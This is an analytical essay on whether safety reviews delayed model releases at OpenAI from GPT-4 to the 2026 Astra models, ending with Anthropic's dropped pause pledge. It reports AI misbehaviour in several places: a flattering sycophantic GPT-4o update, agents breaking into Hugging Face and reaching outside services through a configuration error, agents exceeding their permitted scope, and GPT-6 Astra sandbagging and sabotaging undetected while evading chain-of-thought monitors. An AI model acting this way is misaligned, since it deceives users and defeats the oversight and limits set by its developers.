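Part of the wait may have been deliberate. OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would push other developers to hurry and lower their safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety. It also asked forecasters with good records how changes to the launch would affect the race, and they predicted that waiting a further six months would slow it. The whole wait was only about seven months, so OpenAI did not add the further six.

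OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. OpenAI may have held the launch until the tests were done, or the testers may simply have continued until the launch date.

It is clearer that the outside testers had no veto. The Alignment Research Center never had access to the final version and could not fine-tune the versions it tested. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that no one could reliably judge the launch version until the centre had tested that version and done its own fine-tuning. It released the model without waiting for those tests.

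### One week for GPT-4o

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had a written procedure, the Preparedness Framework, for testing its models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Its first big chance to apply the framework was GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

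Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future.

A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the newspaper a more detailed defence. He said a week was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had started dry runs a few weeks earlier so it could begin as soon as the model arrived. It had also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He still called the approach "not the best way to do it" and said the team had agreed not to do it again.

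The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, the tests took place within one week, and the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that leaders chose the date first and testers had to fit their work in before it. Staff can complete every test on the list and still have no time to investigate a strange result.

In April the preparedness team's representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, agreed on a fallback. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This would have given the testers some influence over which version came out without moving the launch date. It is a sensible way to avoid a delay if the earlier version is safe, and it suggests that leaders thought the date was much harder to change than the model.

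OpenAI also had a Safety Advisory Group, which received a scorecard of a model's risks and advised leaders if changes were needed. The preparedness team warned the group beforehand that it would have little time to study the results. A group with a veto could have refused to decide until it had more time, but nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that this group tried to.

Jan Leike, who co-led a team researching the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team did long-term research and did not run launch reviews, so his departure is weak evidence about the week of tests. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. His account covers the period before GPT-4o, so it is some evidence that the rushed tests were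 not an isolated case.

### The voice mode arrives late

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and launched its text features the same day. At the announcement, it also demonstrated a new voice mode that could respond with emotion and handle interruptions, and said paying users would get it "within a few weeks", according to OODA Loop.

OpenAI planned to begin with a small group of paying subscribers in late June. On 25 June it said it needed another month to "reach our bar to launch". In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to recognise and refuse certain content. It said it was also working on the user experience and on servers that could respond in real time to millions of people.

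VentureBeat mentioned only the refusals as the reason for the delay. The Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post cited both safety and the capacity to handle requests from millions of users. Someone who read only VentureBeat's summary could attribute the whole month's delay to review, although OpenAI had named two other unfinished tasks.

The small group got access from 30 July, about five weeks late. OpenAI had said it expected all Plus subscribers to have the voice mode in the autumn, and it began that wider release on 24 September. This met its revised schedule, but it was 19 weeks after the demonstration and later than OpenAI had first promised.

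The server problem is a weak explanation for the five-week delay to the first stage, because a small group doesn't need capacity for millions. It explains the later wait much better. The user experience could have delayed either stage, so the safety issue, content refusals, may have caused anywhere from none to all of the five weeks.

Safety work could hold up one feature while the rest of the product launched on time. Leaders had given the preparedness team a fixed date for GPT-4o, but a few weeks later they accepted a delay to its voice mode. Delaying the feature cost the company less than delaying the whole model would have, since it was already selling the model. We don't know whether a reviewer refused approval or the product team decided that the voice mode wasn't ready.

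### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models. Eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some at outside groups, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, the model about to come out, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

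Windows Central quoted one tester as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The tester thought OpenAI was hurrying because demand had grown, and called this reckless. The other sources also blamed competition, naming Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation is a reasonable explanation for some tests, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and grade the answers, whereas people would need weeks.

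Automation helps less with faults that nobody has thought of. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, TechBriefly reported.

Example (invented):

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that nobody expects, and each week testers who haven't found it yet have a one in eight chance of doing so. They would need eight weeks on average to find it.

They have a 97 per cent chance of finding it in 26 weeks and a 12.5 per cent chance in one week.

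If software lets them do ten weeks' work in that single week, the probability rises to 74 per cent, which still leaves a one in four chance of missing it. If the software only repeats tests that people have already written, the probability may stay at 12.5 per cent.

The Financial Times' sources also complained that OpenAI had only partly kept a promise to build customised versions of its models, for example by fine-tuning them on biology, to see how far somebody could push them towards misuse. It had done this only with an older and less capable model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping that commitment.

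The other complaint was that staff often tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that engineers were still training. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final versions. It had also disclosed the practice in its system card for o3-mini, a smaller model, which listed a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions evaluated. GPT-4's outside testers had worked on early versions too, so the problem was not new in 2025.

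Testing a checkpoint before the model is finished helps keep the review from delaying the release, but the review will miss any risks that the last changes introduce.

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said publicly that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It added that more effort would probably have revealed higher performance. METR's complaint is more convincing than an anonymous one because METR depends on OpenAI for early access and so had some reason to be polite.

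OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, five days after the newspaper's report. The table compares the three launches.

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Six months | Testing, repairs and other safety work |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Days | The time some testers had with the model |

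As the last column shows, GPT-4's six months and o3's few days cover different work, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. GPT-4's figure includes the repairs, while o3's leaves out both repairs and any testing that OpenAI did before these testers received the model. Nobody has published figures for the same kind of test at each launch. Even so, the testers who compared the time they had for earlier models with the time they had in 2025 reported a large fall.

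The Future of Life Institute's *Where are the safety teams?* quotes Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, who thought the reason was clear. Competition was intense, and AI companies saw safety testing as "an impediment to speeding new models to market". If he was right, executives at these companies agreed with the critics that review delays releases. Google's fast track for Bard suggests the same belief. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card a few weeks before o3 came out.

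An executive who can cut testing from months to days has the final say over it. Safety staff who were building careers by blocking launches would have opposed the cut, and any who did failed to prevent it. Several safety staff or their outside colleagues complained to a newspaper.

OpenAI did not reduce testing at every later launch. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR called its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". OpenAI had answered a list of questions, which made METR more confident in its results, and METR had used software to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. A year later, however, some testers again complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they had far less time before releases.

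### The update that flattered its users

Nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT agree with almost anything, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had approved the update.

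The fault came from changes that had each seemed useful. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

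- Automated evaluations measured its ability at tasks such as mathematics and coding, as well as its personality and general usefulness. These mostly looked good.
- Experienced model designers talked to it at length. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some of the designers said the model felt slightly off.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, concentrated on harm by malicious users. Staff also tested its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
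- A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. They seemed to like it.

None of these launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't part of the launch process. The designers hadn't identified the problem exactly either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

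OpenAI gave the good signals from users more weight than its designers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user data "overrule those vibe checks".

The withdrawal was quick:

1. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday.
2. Staff watched the early feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the update was behaving badly.
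3. Late on Sunday night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm.
4. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The faulty update was in use for up to five days, and users kept a working chatbot throughout. Holding it back would have done users little harm, because they already had the previous version and would have missed only the improvements. Delaying it a week or two to investigate the designers' doubts would probably have been worthwhile, even if the doubts had proved unfounded.

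Model designers sensed the problem, but OpenAI overruled them and didn't name the person who made the decision. The designers had no veto. Poor results on the safety evaluations could block a launch, but only over the harms those evaluations measured. OpenAI also had evaluations for deception and invented facts, but it mostly used them to track progress, not to block launches.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if its measurements were imperfect and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Someone would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, though OpenAI didn't say who.

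This gives future critics a legitimate complaint. A product team can prepare for a test with a known pass mark much more easily than for a designer's feeling that a model is slightly off. The new criteria could delay good updates if OpenAI applied them strictly, but they might change little if executives still decided which feelings mattered. A test for sycophancy also won't catch faults that nobody has identified yet.

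### The open-weight model

On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an open-weight language model, meaning one whose weights anybody could download. It would be the company's first since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI initially aimed to release it in June. Altman then postponed the release because of what he called an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time (as ActuIA reported), not because of safety.

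Altman gave a different reason for the second postponement. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He said he didn't know how long this would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but said that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not withdraw it later.

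OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The "indefinite" delay had lasted about three weeks.

| Product | Promised | Released or rescheduled | Slip | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice mode, small group | Late June 2024 | 30 July 2024 | About five weeks | Content refusals, user experience and servers |
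| Open-weight model, first postponement | June 2025 | Rescheduled for mid-July 2025 | Two to six weeks | A technical breakthrough |
| Open-weight model, second postponement | Mid-July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | About three weeks | More safety tests |

The tests answered part of the complaint Adler had made in April. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played the part of a skilled attacker. They trained the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computer systems. The imagined attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

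Even after this training, the model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. It was generally stronger than other open-weight models, but often only slightly. The researchers concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of risk without being a large advance on the models people could already download. They hadn't given the other open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

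One of the rival models in these comparisons was Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 11 July, the day Altman announced the second postponement. OpenAI must have run some of the comparisons during the three weeks. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, had finished its part of the testing before Kimi K2 came out, so its testing was not holding up the launch.

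This is the clearest case of review delaying a release at OpenAI before the 2026 pauses that Axios covered. Altman gave no other reason in July, and Clark seemed happy with the model's abilities. If everything else was ready, T was mid-July and the delay was about three weeks. A strong new rival may also have given OpenAI a reason to improve its model before releasing it, but nothing published shows that it did so.

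The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the attack tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached the "High" level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to" the decision to release the model. Neither document identifies the person who made that decision or asked for the extra weeks. Altman announced the delay and could clearly have ended it, so the safety staff could hold the model back only as long as he agreed.

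In April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its designers' doubts, and in July it held back an open-weight model that it described as excellent. The company may have learned from the first episode, but releasing the second model would also have been much harder to reverse. Staff could restore the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, but they could not withdraw an open-weight model after release. Waiting three weeks also cost OpenAI little in sales because it was giving the weights away.

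## OpenAI in 2026: paused training and a shelved model

In 2025, extra safety tests delayed OpenAI's open-weight model by about three weeks. In August and September 2026, the company stopped training twice, held back its largest planned training run and shelved the release of a flagship model. The trigger was a July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, as the company acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

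On 18 November OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This supports the critics' second claim, that review delays releases. OpenAI gave no figure, and the statement doesn't show whether safety staff or executives were responsible for the delays.

### From August to November

- **7 August:** OpenAI paused work on its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that fell short of new security requirements.
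- **18 August:** It announced a two-week pause in training for models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.
- **3 September:** It released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations.
- **20 September:** It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and had disclosed this by 25 September.
- **28 September:** It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.
- **29 September:** It released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work.
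- **1 October:** It resumed training.
- **17 November:** It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

The August measures followed from a rule OpenAI had written in advance. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

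On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra had performed well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out this level. It added that Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

"Cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof. It was enough that OpenAI's testers could not show that Astra wasn't dangerous. That standard gives the people who run the evaluations real influence over the schedule, even if somebody else makes the decision.

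The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the new security standards took a lot of engineering and caused significant costs and delays to research. Many tasks stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The engineers prioritized safety and alignment work, so some other work probably waited longer.

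The September pause began after an agent in a training run exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. In August OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Either the staff took longer than this allowed or they at first thought the alert was harmless, and neither suggests that they were eager to stop the work.

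OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and set-up mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some of these let them reach the internet. Engineers repaired the discovered weaknesses before training resumed, so at least part of the pause was spent fixing real faults rather than waiting for review.

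On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, two outside evaluators reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. The evaluators were METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

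### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

The two qualities are closely connected. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file that it has no permission to open. A less persistent agent reports the problem and stops, while a more persistent one may search for another copy, which could be helpful, or for somebody's password, which would not be. Training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks can encourage both kinds of search.

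OpenAI had tested for this before, using an evaluation it built for GPT-6 Astra and informed by the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, exceeded its scope 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Jain's published remarks on GPT-6.1 Astra include no comparable figure. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure, but outsiders can't check the margin or OpenAI's pass mark.

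The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while RedState, a conservative American news site, wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. RedState's description fits later events better, since OpenAI apparently never released GPT-6.1 Astra and went straight to a successor. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it compared the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol but the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, two versions earlier.

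OpenAI upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. The upgrade came the day after OpenAI shelved Astra, so the company had not stopped all releases. It may have held back Astra because only Astra failed the tests, or because it was willing to take more risk with Sol, a less capable model. Having Sol to announce also made the decision easier, since developers still got something new.

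### Paused training and late releases

A pause in training and a delay in release can happen separately. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol during the September training pause, while GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased after training resumed.

Even when a pause directly affects a model, the release may slip by less than the length of the pause, because other unfinished work might have delayed it anyway.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the measures on 7 August, so the measures can't have delayed it by more than that. They probably delayed it somewhat, because OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the two-week training pause included Astra and no other work was holding up the release, the pause alone would have delayed it by two weeks.

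The upper limit on Astra's delay is higher if we count every measure since the July incident. OpenAI began its response on 5 July, 60 days before the release, and soon stopped its models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, which may also have slowed Astra. The incident therefore delayed Astra by between a few days and almost nine weeks, and two weeks is a reasonable guess.

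Those figures are for the first users. OpenAI said paying ChatGPT customers would get Astra over the following days. It limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, with no end date for the restriction.

The best available measure of the delay from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the wait for its successor. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra may be better than the model OpenAI withheld, in which case this figure overstates their loss.

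GPT-6.2 Astra may itself have come out late. The September pause could have delayed it by up to 11 days, and the earlier pause could have added another two weeks if the model was already training in August. But OpenAI never announced an earlier release date for it.

| What OpenAI held up | For how long | Possible delay to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Varied by task | GPT-6 Astra: up to 27 days |
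| Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks | Up to two weeks for a model that still needed this training |
| Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August | Unknown |
| Training of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra: up to 11 days |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently for good | A new flagship about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned |

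The rows overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. They also leave out the extra computing needed for monitoring, which continues after the pauses end. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. With a fixed number of computers, a run that spends 10 weeks generating and scoring answers could take 12 weeks with monitoring. OpenAI can avoid the extra two weeks by buying more computers, which would increase its spending instead of delaying the release.

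### Whether releases became less frequent

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little under two months after the GPT-5.6 models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The next Astra followed 75 days later, or almost 11 weeks. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, the gap would have been between four and just over eight weeks. The gap between OpenAI's flagship releases therefore grew somewhat, and the October release would have prevented most or all of that increase.

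With so few releases, an ordinary engineering problem could cause the same change. The rate also depends on which releases we count. If we include GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI made new models available on three dates in those 11 weeks. Engadget suggested in September that GPT-6 Astra might be the company's last major release for a while, which proved too pessimistic.

OpenAI was already slower than its rivals before it shelved a model. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that the company had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its competitors. The launch came after the August pauses, so safety work may explain some of the gap, but the analysts did not say how much.

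Competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI waited. By the time GPT-6.2 arrived, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. These results come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026), which also gives the scores on that index after OpenAI's November launch:

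| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |

The old Astra scored about the same as the new Sol, so OpenAI's main product had fallen well behind. Even the new flagship did not rank first.

OpenAI's delay bears on the critics' third claim, that delay does more harm than it prevents. A customer who wanted the most capable model in October could buy one from a rival, so the public lost less from the delay than OpenAI did. The public would lose more if every leading developer waited at once. The harm that OpenAI's safeguards were meant to prevent was also real. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

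### The review process OpenAI described in November

The day after it launched GPT-6.2, OpenAI explained its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The procedures divide a model's life into three stages and require a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

1. **Research.** Engineers train and test the model in systems cut off from the internet. OpenAI relies mainly on this isolation and on monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave as intended.
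2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before this stage, staff test whether it evades security restrictions and how it behaves on recorded coding tasks.
3. **External deployment.** Customers get access. Staff first run more safety evaluations and automated attacks, and for the most capable models OpenAI also uses outside testers.

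OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, 日本時事新聞 reported. That figure excludes the time it takes to give the order, which was two and a half hours in September.

Reviews at the earlier stages could lengthen the wait before a launch by adding points at which a model can be held up. They could also shorten it by giving engineers a chance to find faults before the launch date, which should reduce the late surprises that product teams in the interview studies complained about.

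The other change is the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear power and aviation companies already write them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally as rigorous as a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

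A safety case requires the people who want to proceed to show why the model is safe, whereas in an ordinary review a tester who wants to hold it back has to find something wrong with it. A gap in the evidence for safety can therefore be enough to stop a model. If OpenAI applies the idea strictly, it could cause longer delays than adding more tests would.

It is unclear how strictly OpenAI applies the idea of a safety case. In September it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power. Seven weeks later it listed them among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI may have made fast progress, or it may be using the name for documents that fall well short of the original idea.

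OpenAI was also vague about who decides. It said its judgments at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that had little time to study GPT-4o's test results in 2024. That wording would allow some models to move forward without the group seeing them. Under the April 2025 framework, the group is made up of company leaders and makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

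The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above them and oversees these decisions. Since 2024 it has had the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Board members hold this formal veto, not the people who test the models.

Lower-level staff may have a narrower veto. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra. A model that fails this evaluation presumably can't go to employees until somebody fixes the model or changes the rule. A failure would also delay the release, because employees use a model before customers do.

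### A veto, or executives under pressure

RedState described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI's "own safety team wouldn't clear". Some of the evidence supports this. Researchers raised the concerns, the head of safety systems explained the decision, and OpenAI gave up a flagship release planned for the following month. The news came out the day before the company's developer conference, when executives would normally want to talk about new products.

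But nobody has published an account of a disagreement between the safety staff and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman had publicly backed a slower pace after Anthropic's chief executive called for one earlier that month. If he and the researchers agreed that the model wasn't ready, we can't infer from the outcome who would have won had they disagreed. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it, or simply been the best person to explain it.

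The earlier launch of GPT-6 Astra is evidence that OpenAI's safety team doesn't block launches whenever it can. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for bad intentions. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. These abilities made the model harder to supervise, which was an obvious reason to ask for more time. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had done better than its predecessor on most other safety tests.

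The rival explanation is that executives were responding to outside pressure, and the timing fits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the August slowdown one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back model development over security concerns. The slowdown came weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, when their companies were under pressure to take responsibility for misuse of their models.

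OpenAI was also lobbying for regulation. It announced support for four California bills and said it would promote international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. A company with that policy benefits if it can point to a model it has held back. However, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had shelved the model mainly to impress politicians, it would probably have wanted to announce the decision itself, although companies sometimes release news by briefing a newspaper.

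Some of the pressure came too late to explain the decisions in August and September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleged the company put growth ahead of safety. That was in November, around the time OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of outside evaluators. The lawsuit may have influenced how OpenAI described its safety process on 18 November, but it can't have caused a decision made seven weeks earlier. Executives may already have expected lawsuits after the July incident, however.

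The outside evaluators don't have a veto either. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that nobody was forcing OpenAI to let these groups in, but their access fell short of what Altman had promised in September. OpenAI connected the arrangement to commitments it had made at the White House. Letting the evaluators in was probably a voluntary decision that political pressure made more attractive.

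Investors' interests are less clear. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings. Delaying a flagship model costs revenue and lets rivals move ahead, but a second break-in shortly before a listing could cost far more.

An executive who cared only about the share price could therefore make the same decision to wait as a cautious safety researcher, so the decision is poor evidence of which of them made it.

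The test for unauthorised behaviour is more informative. OpenAI built it after the Hugging Face incident, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exceeded its permitted scope, was already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did well on the test, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a problem similar to Sol's. The simplest explanation is that a public failure led executives to set a stricter standard, and safety staff then measured each model against it. The staff's findings mattered because of a decision by executives, who could relax the standard again.

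The reorganisation of OpenAI's safety staff also suggests that they were not in control. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Either way, executives were reorganising the testers during the same summer in which testing caused its longest public delays.

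The board committee may be a stronger check than it used to be. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined it in September. The next day, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). His appointment shows that public critics can still get influential safety roles. But he came from outside the company, so it is little evidence of whether employees who delay products get promoted. There is also no public record of the committee using its power to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

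Whoever made that decision was willing to release a more powerful model soon afterwards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring, tightened filters for dangerous requests and gave paying customers access on launch day.

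## Anthropic: a dropped pledge and announced delays

Anthropic develops the Claude models and presents safety as part of its purpose. In the bear-caging critique, a safety team works against an employer that wants to launch. That opposition is less clear at Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argues for slowing down.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Over the next nine months it nevertheless withheld a model from the public, interrupted some training and postponed work on its next generation of models.

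### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, and each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic pledged that if a model's abilities outgrew the safeguards, it would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. This gave safety staff a strong rule to cite, although executives could rewrite it.

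Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development.

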